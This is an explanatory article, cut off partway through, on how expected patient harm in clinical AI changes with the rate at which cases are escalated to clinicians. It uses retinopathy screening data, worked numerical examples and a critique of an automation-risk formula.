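# How expected harm changes with human oversight in clinical AI

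## Levels of autonomy, oversight and expected harm

Clinical AI systems are programs that turn a patient's data, such as a photograph of the eye or a list of medicines, into a diagnosis or a decision about care. They differ in autonomy, the extent to which their decisions take effect without a clinician's approval. Some systems decide every case alone, some only make suggestions to a doctor, and many decide some cases and leave the rest to a person. Escalation means passing a case to a clinician instead of letting the AI's decision take effect, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases that are escalated.

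Escalating more cases gives clinicians more chances to catch the software's mistakes, but it also takes up their time and keeps patients waiting, and clinicians make mistakes too. Expected harm therefore changes with the escalation rate, but it may not keep falling as the rate rises. A plot of expected harm against the escalation rate is a trade-off curve. A hospital deciding how much human review to pay for needs at least a rough idea of its own curve.

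For now, most systems are towards the supervised end of the range. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) conclude that software that carries out several clinical steps with little live review is mostly beyond current practice, and that the oversight standards and escalation rules for it are unclear.

### From AI alone to clinician alone

The longest-established use of AI that decides alone is screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Doctors can prevent nearly all of the vision loss if they find the disease early, so people with diabetes should have an eye examination every year. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make the diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. The evidence came from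 Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues' *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), which enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics.

A member of staff photographs each eye, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. A patient with a negative result comes back in 12 months, and a patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* says that the system makes the diagnosis alone, with no human oversight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* adds the qualification that the output is a referral and not a final diagnosis. This affects harm because a specialist will examine a patient with a false alarm and can correct the error, whereas nobody may look again at a missed case for a year.

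Such screening is still rare. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, put the first two authorised systems at less than 0.1% of US retinopathy screenings, several years after approval. (The team includes staff of AEYE Health, which makes a competing system.)

A clinic can also use retrospective review, in which the AI decides and a clinician checks afterwards. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024), two retinal specialists reviewed all 2,282 images from 1,141 patients screened by an IDx-DR machine. They did this for a study, but a clinic could run the same check routinely, on every patient or on a sample. If the reviewers find a missed case, they can call the patient back, but the diagnosis will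 still be late.

Breast screening offers an example of the mixed arrangement, in which the AI decides some cases and escalates others. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself and leaves the rest to at least one radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Screening programmes across Europe have every mammogram read twice, and Vara says around 97% turn out normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software will presumably clear a smaller share, since many healthy breasts do not look clearly normal on a mammogram.

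Further along, the AI proposes and a clinician signs off on every decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* gives the example of a tool that labels a photograph of a skin lesion benign or malignant. The doctor looks at the photograph and the label, then makes the diagnosis. At the far end, the clinician decides alone, like a dentist who reads an X-ray without software. The escalation rate is 100% in both arrangements, but the clinician sees the AI's answer only in the first. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose using both within one system. The clinician would get the AI's prediction for some escalated cases, but not for cases outside what the software can handle.

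Several authors have turned this range into a numbered scale. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed a five-level scale in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) lists its levels as data presentation, decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, from Harvard's AI in medicine programme, presents the scale as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

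Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, applied a similar scale to a single task, setting the dose of a drug. At the lower levels, the software suggests a dose to a doctor, or changes the dose itself while doctors check continually. At higher levels, it changes the dose unsupervised and calls for help when it is uncertain, and at the highest level there is no human backup. They also warn that the level of autonomy does not measure risk. A lawnmower and a car can have the same autonomy, but a lawnmower that fails leaves only a badly cut lawn. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use its software's level of autonomy to work out how many patients the software will hurt.

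### Three meanings of "more oversight"

Oversight is any human check on the AI's decisions, before or after they take effect. A hospital that promises more oversight could mean that clinicians will review more cases, review each case more deeply, or review cases earlier. The hospital can choose each of these separately, and each has its own drawbacks.

Clinicians can increase oversight by reviewing more cases or by reviewing each case in more depth. The number of cases reviewed is the easiest to measure. Depth depends on how long the clinician spends on a case, what information they have and whether a second person also reviews it. Double reading of mammograms in Europe adds depth, because a second radiologist reads the same mammograms.

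The vocabulary for the timing of oversight is the most developed, partly because payment depends on timing. The May 2026 revision of the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy that guides the wording of US codes for medical services, divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, nothing happens until a clinician accepts or rejects the recommendation. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for example through an alert. Level III software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician steps in, so review happens during treatment.

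*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) makes a related distinction between a human "in the loop", without whom the system cannot proceed, and a human "on the loop", who monitors and may intervene. This distinction covers when the person can act, but not how many cases they review or how carefully.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* cautions that a single autonomy label can hide differences of this kind, and the retinopathy study by Riotto and colleagues shows how large they can be. Two specialists reviewed each patient's images, which is about as much oversight as anyone could ask for in the number and depth of reviews. Yet every decision had already taken effect, so the escalation rate was zero. If a doctor instead approved each AI recommendation after a two-second glance, the escalation rate would be 100%, but the check might be worth very little.

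The horizontal axis of the trade-off curve must therefore have one fixed meaning, and here it is the escalation rate. Coverage, the share of cases that the AI decides alone, is one minus that rate. Each curve holds the depth and timing of review constant, so a hospital that gives its reviewers twice as long per case moves to a different curve rather than along the same one.

### What counts as harm

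Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over outcomes and averaged over cases. For one patient:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

where each p is the chance of an outcome and each s is a number for how bad it is.

An estimate of expected harm should include delay as well as wrong diagnoses. If it counts only wrong diagnoses, it will favour human review too much. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues note that specialists who grade retinal photographs remotely do so days or weeks after the visit, and that they reject many images as too poor to grade when the patient has already gone home. Even in rich countries, more than half of patients with diabetes miss the yearly examination, and some of them will lose sight without ever having been misdiagnosed.

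*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%. If that effect held everywhere, software that screened every patient and caught 87% of disease would find far more of it than a perfect specialist who saw only half the patients.

Expected harm also includes refused treatment. For example, software that handles repeat prescriptions, as in a Utah pilot that reduces physician review in stages, can turn down a drug that the patient needs. Unnecessary treatment is a harm too, as are the tests, worry and specialist appointments that follow a false alarm.

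Expected harm can depend as much on the severity of errors as on their probability. In a British evaluation covering more than 200,000 screening visits, the medical-device company Remidio reported that its software detected 87% of all retinopathy cases that warrant referral, but about 99% of moderate-to-severe cases and about 97% of the most advanced cases (*Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy*, The New Indian Express). If the misses are mostly mild cases that another examination will pick up in time, expected harm is lower than the raw count of misses suggests. Clinician sign-off does not reduce severity to zero. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* assigns a separate risk tier to decision-support errors that can reach the patient despite sign-off.

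Few studies directly measure how expected harm changes with oversight. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, most of the evidence on retinal AI comes from studies of diagnostic accuracy, not from trials that follow patient outcomes. A trade-off curve based on such data has to use a proxy for harm, usually missed disease.

### Sensitivity, specificity, threshold and calibration

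The largest of the three trials that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report is enough to show how the accuracy terms work. About 12.3% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. For every 1,000 such patients, the trial's results translate into these numbers:

| | Software reports disease | Software reports no disease |
|---|---|---|
| 123 patients with disease | 114 | 9 |
| 877 patients without disease | 76 | 801 |

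Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags (114 of 123, or 93%). Specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears (801 of 877, or 91%). Even though both rates exceed 90%, 76 of the 190 positive results are false alarms, because people without the disease far outnumber those with it. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 97%, or about 3 to 21 missed cases per 1,000 people tested.

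To calculate expected harm, someone has to choose how severe each type of error is. Suppose a missed case counts as 20 and a needless referral as 1. The total for 9 missed cases and 76 needless referrals is then 9 × 20 + 76 × 1 = 256, or 0.256 per patient, and missed cases make up 70% of it. If the clinic counted a missed case as 5 instead, the total for the same software would be 121, and most of it would come from needless referrals.

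The clinic can also add a clinician to the process. The software scores each patient on how likely disease is and still clears those with low scores on its own, but a clinician reads everyone else's images before any referral. The threshold is the score at which a case goes to the clinician. If the clinic uses the same threshold as the trial's software, then of every 1,000 patients, 190 go to the clinician, an escalation rate of 19%, and nine who have disease are wrongly cleared.

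A more cautious clinic could lower the threshold. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the software then escalates 300 patients and misses four with disease. The sensitivity of its sorting rises to 97% and its specificity drops to 79%, which is the usual trade-off. The clinician reads 110 more sets of images, five of them from people with disease.

Calibration is how closely the software's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. The cautious clinic's software clears 700 patients. If its stated confidence in those all-clears averages 99.4%, about four of the 700 should have the disease. If 20 have it, the software is overconfident, and a clinic that trusted the stated figure has about five times as many missed cases as it planned for.

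Neural networks, the kind of program behind most medical image analysis, are often overconfident. Jia and colleagues point out that correct answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A badly calibrated score can therefore still put patients in a useful order for review. But the clinic cannot tell from the score how many sick people fall on the wrong side of the threshold. To find out, it has to check a sample of its own cleared patients.

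### Three shapes of curve

Expected harm can be plotted against the escalation rate. At a rate of 0%, the AI decides every case, and at 100%, a clinician decides every case, with or without the AI's advice. In a hypothetical example, expected harm is 100 units at 0% and 40 units at 100%.

If the line between them is straight, escalating half the cases reduces harm to 70, and reviewing the last tenth of cases reduces harm by the same amount as reviewing the first tenth.

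Expected harm may also fall steeply at first and then level off as more cases are escalated to clinicians. For example, it might fall to 45 units when half the cases are escalated and to 40 when all of them are. A hospital short of staff could then escalate only half its cases with little additional harm.

The last possibility is that harm falls and then rises. It might drop to 25 when a hospital sends half its cases to doctors, then climb back to 40 when it sends all of them. The pattern in a real system depends on how well the system chooses which cases to escalate and how the extra work affects the reviewers.

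All of these curves start at 100 with the AI alone and end at 40 with full clinician review, so researchers cannot distinguish between them without also measuring harm at intermediate levels of oversight.

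## How expected harm is calculated as oversight increases

The harm behind these curves comes from three places. If the AI decides a case alone and gets it wrong, the error reaches the patient. If a clinician reviews the case, the clinician may miss the AI's error, or may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A patient whose case goes to a clinician also has to wait, sometimes while the disease gets worse. At any escalation rate, then:

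expected harm = (harm from AI errors in cases it decides alone + harm from errors left or introduced in escalated cases + harm from delay) ÷ number of cases

Computer scientists use sums of this kind to train systems that pass some cases to a person, which they call "learning to defer". In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) add the penalty for the AI's errors on the cases it keeps to the penalty for the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. They also allow an extra penalty for each case passed on, which a clinic could use to represent the harm of waiting.

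### The effect of escalating one more case

Suppose a clinic is about to let its AI decide on a patient, then sends the case to a clinician instead. The patient's expected harm under the AI alone, a, drops out of the total. Their expected harm after review, r, takes its place, and r includes any harm from the wait. Nothing else in the sum changes, so:

harm prevented by the escalation = a − r

If r is larger than a, the escalation makes things worse.

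To calculate a and r, the clinic needs the chance p that the AI is wrong about this patient, the severity s of an error, and the reviewer detection rate d, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. It also needs the chance u that the reviewer spoils a correct decision, and the harm w from waiting. Then:

a = ps

r = (1 − d)ps + u(1 − p)s + w

a − r = dps − u(1 − p)s − w

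Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the AI's errors and makes 0.5% of its correct decisions wrong, and that the delay for review causes no harm. For a patient with a 9% chance of an AI error, review prevents 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 expected errors and introduces 0.005 × 0.91, or about 0.005, so it is a good use of the reviewer's time. For a patient with a 0.1% chance of an AI error, review prevents only 0.0008 expected errors and still introduces about 0.005, so the patient is safer without it.

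Mozannar and Sontag prove a simple version of this rule, in which all errors count the same and asking the expert is free. The best system passes a case to the expert only if the AI is at least as likely as the expert to get it wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the cost of review to the comparison. If enough errors remain after review, or review costs enough, no case is worth reviewing, however low the software's confidence.

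A reviewer can help by being better than the AI on the cases they get, even if they are worse overall. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves this for accuracy and tests it with simulated reviewers. The paper's software predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. It was right on 92.7% of all days and 93.05% of the days it escalated, so a reviewer had to be right more than 93.05% of the time on those days to improve accuracy. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

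The software escalated days on which it was slightly more accurate than usual because Yu and colleagues counted a missed warm day as 100 and a false alarm as 3. Many of the "safe" predictions it escalated were probably right but would be very harmful if wrong. Accuracy and expected harm can therefore move in opposite directions. Reviewers who were right only 70% of the time lowered accuracy to 84%, but they cut the average daily harm from about 2.6 to 1.6, on a scale where a single review counts as 1, because they caught many of the missed warm days.

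### Random and selective escalation

If a clinic picks cases to escalate at random, each one prevents the same amount of harm on average, whether it is the first or the last. With H(e) for expected harm at escalation rate e:

H(e) = H(0) − e × [H(0) − H(1)]

Expected harm, plotted against the level of human oversight, is a straight line from the AI alone to full clinician review. The line slopes upward if clinicians do more harm than the AI.

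A clinic can reduce expected harm faster by first escalating the cases with the largest a − r, the expected harm that review prevents. Each additional review then prevents no more harm than the one before it, so the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. It reaches its lowest point when a − r falls to zero. If the clinic escalates more cases after that, review does more harm than good in those cases, and the curve rises.

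Yu and colleagues prove that the curve is convex, or bowl-shaped. Their short proof lists the reductions in expected harm from largest to smallest and subtracts them from the total one at a time. Any list of numbers sorted this way has diminishing returns, so the proof doesn't show how steep the first part of the curve will be. That depends on how well the AI's uncertainty identifies the cases in which review helps. If its uncertainty doesn't distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones, the curve is a straight line.

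The proof also holds only if escalating one case does not affect any others. This condition can fail in a busy clinic, where one more escalated case can lengthen the wait for everyone behind it.

### A worked example with 10,000 decisions

The figures in this example are invented. An AI makes 10,000 decisions, and 200 of them are harmful errors. The clinic sorts the decisions from least to most certain and divides them into ten groups of 1,000. The groups contain 90, 45, 25, 15, 10, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1 errors. Reviewers correct 80% of the AI's errors in the cases they see and introduce 5 new errors per 1,000 cases. All errors are equally severe, and waiting does no harm.

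| Escalation rate | AI errors in the 1,000 cases just added | AI errors nobody reviews | AI errors reviewers miss | Errors reviewers introduce | Total harmful errors | Total with random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 90 | 110 | 18 | 5 | 133 | 189 |
| 20% | 45 | 65 | 27 | 10 | 102 | 178 |
| 30% | 25 | 40 | 32 | 15 | 87 | 167 |
| 40% | 15 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 80 | 156 |
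| 50% | 10 | 15 | 37 | 25 | 77 | 145 |
| 60% | 6 | 9 | 38.2 | 30 | 77.2 | 134 |
| 70% | 4 | 5 | 39 | 35 | 79 | 123 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 39.6 | 40 | 81.6 | 112 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 39.8 | 45 | 85.8 | 101 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 90 |

In the first 1,000 reviews, reviewers correct 72 errors and introduce 5, a net reduction of 67. The net reduction is 31 in the next 1,000 reviews, and 15, 7 and 3 in the three groups of 1,000 after that. The sixth group contains only 6 AI errors. Reviewers correct 4.8 of them on average and introduce 5, so the total number of errors rises by 0.2.

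If the clinic goes from reviewing 50% of cases to reviewing 100%, its reviewers look at another 5,000 cases, in which they correct 12 AI errors and introduce 25. The total number of errors rises from 77 to 90, but full review is still much safer than no review.

Random escalation also ends at 90 errors, but only after the clinic reviews all 10,000 cases. With sorted cases, it reaches 87 after 3,000 reviews. The sorted curve is nearly flat at the bottom, staying between 77 and 80 errors for escalation rates from 40% to 70%.

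Counting the harm from delay would lower the escalation rate at which total expected harm is smallest. Suppose that for every 1,000 cases escalated, waiting does as much harm as 4 errors. The total is then 96 when 40% of cases are escalated, 97 at 50% and 130 at 100%, so the clinic should escalate no more than 40%.

A clinic that is free to stop adding reviews will never reach the right-hand side of the curve, where more review raises cost. Yu and colleagues found that, with perfect knowledge of the savings, cost never rose with the review budget if the budget was only an upper limit. When they forced each method to review an exact share of days, some of the curves turned upward. Requiring a clinician to sign off every decision has the same effect as a forced quota.

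Some clinical evidence suggests that expected harm is lowest at an intermediate level of oversight. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors and an AI on photographs of the retina. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the AI's was about 4%, but the best division of the images between them reduced it to about 3.5%. Part of this gain came from using the time the AI saved to get extra opinions on the images that doctors still read. The result therefore combines the effects of changing the escalation rate and the depth of review.

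### What moves the lowest point

In the worked example, a group of 1,000 cases is worth reviewing if reviewers correct more than 5 errors in it. At a detection rate of 80%, the group must contain more than 6.25 AI errors. A worse reviewer needs a group with more errors in it, so the best escalation rate falls:

| Reviewer detection rate | AI errors per 1,000 at which review breaks even | Best escalation rate | Harmful errors at the best rate | Harmful errors at 100% |
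|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.3 | 60% | 49 | 60 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 50% | 77 | 90 |
| 60% | 8.3 | 50% | 114 | 130 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 40% | 150 | 170 |
| 30% | 16.7 | 30% | 167 | 190 |
| 10% | 50 | 10% | 196 | 230 |

The detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, affects harm much more than it affects the best escalation rate. When it falls from 95% to 40%, the best escalation rate falls only from 60% to 40%, but harmful errors triple. If reviewers catch fewer than 25% of errors, reviewing every case causes more harm than using the AI alone. Below about 6% detection, the best escalation rate is zero.

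The errors that reviewers introduce have more influence on which escalation rate minimizes expected harm. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the best escalation rate rises from 50% to 80% when they introduce 2 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 5. If they introduce none and waiting is harmless, harm keeps falling until every case is escalated. To tell whether it is reviewing too much, a clinic therefore has to count both the AI errors its clinicians catch and the correct AI decisions they overturn.

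The reviewers so far have checked the AI's answers, but clinicians can also decide each case from scratch. Suppose they get 0.9% of cases wrong, regardless of how difficult the AI found them. At full review, they would make 90 errors in 10,000 cases, the same total as the checkers. At 50% escalation, they would make 45 errors in the 5,000 cases they decide, and the AI would make 15 in the rest, for a total of 60 instead of the checkers' 77. Real clinicians probably find many of the same cases difficult as the AI does, which would make the total of 60 too low.

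When clinicians decide every case from scratch, the quality of the AI no longer affects expected harm. A similar thing happens in a test in *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in businesses. A system that sends every case to people gets the success rate assumed for those people, so it can qualify as reliable without deciding any cases itself.

At lower escalation rates a better AI changes the answer. If the AI in the example made half as many errors in every group, the best escalation rate would fall from 50% to 40%, with 50 harmful errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, estimated a similar shift for ordinary people checking factual statements. They measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, then used the results to predict what would happen with different AI models:

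| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide every case, with the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the best mixture | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people in the best mixture | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Sending every case to people was slightly better than sending none with the older model, but clearly worse with the newer one. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, and doctors reading scans may contribute more than they did, but a clinic that upgrades its AI will probably need to change its escalation rate.

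The example also assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching errors in every group. Suppose they catch only 30% of errors in the group where the AI is least certain, because those cases are hard for people too, and 80% everywhere else. The first 1,000 reviews then prevent 22 errors and the second 1,000 prevent 31. The clinic should therefore review the second group first, even though the AI makes half as many errors there.

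Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, found a gap of this kind in 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was time to check 20% of the 720. One method put the most suspicious answers first, and another also considered how easy an error would be to fix and how much it mattered. Both sent about 40% of the wrong answers for review, but after corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained with the first method and 72% with the second. Fixed rules made the corrections, so the test does not show how much the second method would help human reviewers.

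### Srivastava and Sah's formula

In February 2026, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, proposed a more compact formula for use in any industry, including healthcare:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI fails on a decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. If acting on a failed output always causes harm, then P(H | F, A) is the probability that a person or machine acts on it. A hospital can lower that probability by requiring a clinician to confirm each output.

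The main numerical example is an invented lender that makes 1,000 decisions a month. Its AI fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation (A = 0.9), 85% of failures get past reviewers, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision. With low automation (A = 0.1), only 15% get past them, and the expected loss falls to $225. The difference is $1.05 million a month, and the added oversight costs $100,000.

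To find the best level of automation, Srivastava and Sah add the cost of running the system, C_auto, and the cost of oversight, C_oversight. They then look for the level at which a small change in automation leaves the total unchanged:

dC_auto/dA + dC_oversight/dA + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A)/dA = 0

At the best level of automation, a little more automation would save as much in running and oversight costs as it would add in expected loss. This level is lower when the AI fails more often or its failures are more severe.

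A point that meets this condition could be a maximum instead of a minimum. Srivastava and Sah rule that out by assuming that both costs and P(H | F, A) are convex in A. If P(H | F, A) is convex, each step away from full automation prevents no more harm than the step before. Because the model assumes these diminishing returns, it provides no evidence that the first escalations prevent the most harm. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the true relationship could be a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a sudden jump, and that it may differ between fields.

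The best level of automation depends on which of these shapes applies. If harm and oversight costs both follow straight lines between the lender's two levels of automation, each cut of 0.1 in automation prevents about $131 of expected loss per decision and costs $12.50, so the lender should cut automation as far as it can. If each cut cost $150 instead, the lender should make none. With straight lines, a mixed arrangement is never best. With an S-shaped curve, the first few cuts from full automation might prevent little harm, and a lender that tried only those could wrongly conclude that oversight does not work.

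Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to the 2012 software failure that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They put the maximum loss at $500 million and P(H | F, A) at 0.9, which gives a P(F) of about 0.98. This does not test the formula, because a single loss cannot determine two probabilities, and swapping the 0.9 and the 0.98 would fit just as well.

### Harm that the formula leaves out

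The formula assumes that harm happens only when the AI fails and its faulty output takes effect. This may be close enough for a trading firm, but in a clinic it leaves out harm to patients whose doctors overrule a correct AI, or whose disease progresses while a correct answer waits for approval.

In the example of 10,000 decisions, the AI fails on 2%, or 200. At 50% escalation, 52 of these failures get through (15 that nobody reviews and 37 that reviewers miss), so P(H | F, A) is 0.26. At 100% escalation it is 0.20. The formula therefore gives 52 harmful errors at 50% escalation and 40 at 100%, which makes full review look best. The real totals are 77 and 90, so full review results in 13 more harmful errors than 50% escalation.

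Under this assumption, review can stop a failure or let it through, but never cause harm. The harm term therefore cannot rise as oversight increases, unless the extra work makes reviewers worse at catching errors. Total cost can still rise, because reviewers must be paid. A hospital that used the formula would see only a financial reason to limit review. With enough money, it would review everything and cause 13 more harmful errors than it would at 50% review.

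The repair is to add what is missing:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H] + expected harm caused by review and delay

At 50% escalation, with every error counted as 1 unit of harm, expected harm is 0.02 × 0.26 + 0.0025 = 0.0077 per decision, or 77 errors in 10,000 decisions.

Srivastava and Sah also assume that the AI's failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. This holds in the worked example, where the same AI makes the same 200 errors at every escalation rate. As they acknowledge, the assumption could fail in practice if highly automated systems are tested more or handle more unusual cases. They hold the average severity of harm constant when they calculate the effect of more automation. If reviewers mostly catch mild errors, the remaining errors will be more severe on average, and the formula will overstate the benefit of oversight.

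The paper's A is the highest of three scores, for who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect failures, rather than the escalation rate. The score for who decides has only three values: a human decides, a human approves, or the system decides. None of these fits a clinic whose AI decides half the cases and escalates the rest.

### Splitting a budget between the AI and its oversight

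Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving the AI's failure rate has the same effect as halving the share of failures that get past oversight. Srivastava and Sah use this to divide a fixed budget between a better model and better oversight. At the best split, the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount of expected loss.

They conclude that when a high share of failures get through, more of the budget should go to oversight. This does not follow from their equation alone. With the lender's figures, cutting the AI's failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 per decision if 85% of failures get through, but only $75 if 15% do, so improving the model is worth more when oversight is weak. Stopping one more percentage point of failures saves $15 in both cases. Their conclusion also depends on oversight being cheaper to improve when there is little of it, which is plausible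 but has to be supported by data on costs.

Following the rule can even lead to the worst split. Srivastava and Sah say they assume diminishing returns, but their stated condition is only that more spending lowers risk. Suppose a hospital has two units of money, and each unit removes either a third of the original failure rate or a third of the original share of failures that gets through. Spending one unit on each leaves 2/3 × 2/3 = 44% of the original loss, and the last dollar reduces the loss equally on both sides, as the rule requires. Spending both units on either one leaves only 33%.

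Leaving out the harm caused by review also distorts the choice between a better AI and better reviewers. Suppose the clinic with 10,000 decisions can afford either an AI that makes half as many errors in every group or training that raises its reviewers' detection rate from 80% to 95%. If every case is reviewed, Srivastava and Sah's formula gives 20 remaining harmful errors with the better AI and 10 with the better reviewers, so the training looks twice as good. When the errors introduced by review are included and each option uses its best escalation rate, the total is 50 with the better AI and 49 with the better reviewers, but the better AI needs only 4,000 reviews, compared with 6,000 for the better reviewers.

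## How a system decides which cases to escalate

In the worked example, the clinic sorted 10,000 decisions by certainty and reviewed the least certain first. A real system has to sort its cases before anyone knows the right answers, so it needs a score it can calculate for each one. The score might be the probability the software assigns to its own answer, how closely repeated runs agree, or how many separate programs raise an alarm.

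### Drawing a risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the cases that the AI decides alone against coverage. To draw one, researchers take past cases whose correct answers they know, and then:

1. run the AI on every case and record its answer and its score
2. sort the cases by score
3. set the threshold so low that the AI keeps every case, and record its error rate
4. raise the threshold slightly, so that the lowest-scoring cases go to a clinician, and record the coverage and the error rate among the cases that remain
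5. repeat until the AI keeps nothing.

For the 10,000 invented decisions, some of the points on the curve are:

| Coverage | AI errors among the cases it keeps | Error rate among the cases it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 of 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 110 of 9,000 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 65 of 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 15 of 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2 of 2,000 | 0.1% |

With a useless score, the error rate would stay at 2% however many cases the AI handed over.

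The curve leaves out what happens to escalated cases. To calculate expected harm from the curve, a clinic multiplies the error rate by coverage to get the unreviewed errors per case (0.3% × 50% = 0.15%, or 15 in 10,000), then adds the harm from review and delay.

The error rate on the curve is also an average over all the cases the AI keeps, and the rate is higher for cases just above the threshold. At 80% coverage the average is 0.8%, but the least certain 1,000 of the kept cases contain 25 errors, a rate of 2.5%. A clinic that looks only at the average will keep some cases that it should have escalated.

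### Chow's rule, selective classification and learning to defer

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of this trade-off back to a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow. Chow gave a wrong answer a cost of 1 and a refusal to answer a fixed cost t, somewhere between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of the most likely answer, the machine should refuse when:

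1 − p > t

A clinic that thinks a review is one-twentieth as bad as an error would set t at 0.05, and the AI would escalate every case where its confidence was below 95%. This rule minimises the total harm from errors and escalations, and no other rule produces fewer errors at the same escalation rate.

Chow also showed that t gives the slope of the curve of errors against refusals. Cases at the threshold each have a probability t of being wrong, so a clinic at t = 0.05 that escalates another 100 cases prevents about five errors. At t = 0.01, another 100 escalations prevent only about one. The curve in the worked example flattens in the same way. This result depends on p being the true probability, which real software only estimates.

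Selective classification doesn't require the designer to set a penalty for refusing a case. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out its theory in 2010. One part of the system answers cases, and another decides which cases to keep. The designer seeks either the lowest error rate among kept cases at a given coverage, which is the share of cases kept, or the highest coverage at a given error rate. A hospital whose doctors can read 300 of every 1,000 scans would seek the lowest error rate at 70% coverage. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to use a sample of labelled cases to pick a threshold for a neural network, so that the error rate among kept cases will very probably stay below a chosen limit. That guarantee no longer applies if later patients differ from the sample.

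Neither method accounts for how likely the clinician is to be wrong about the escalated case. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong about one patient's rash and a 20% chance of being wrong about another's cough. Either method would escalate the rash first. But if the clinician is wrong about 40% of such rashes and 5% of such coughs, the clinic should escalate the cough and leave the rash to the AI.

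Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, takes this into account. Like Mozannar and Sontag's version, it minimises the combined errors of the AI and the clinician, so it learns which cases the clinician handles well. It needs a record of clinicians' own decisions on similar cases, which many hospitals lack for the task. It also usually treats the clinician's accuracy as fixed, although a tired clinician may do worse.

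### Agreement between repeated runs

Recent clinical studies mostly use selective classification. They measure the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, but none of those described here measured clinicians' errors on the escalated cases. They therefore provide only part of what is needed to calculate expected harm.

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of two scores. The paper's agent runs on a hospital's own computers. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. In 551 cases from one institution's records, covering seven diseases, it got 499 right and 52 wrong.

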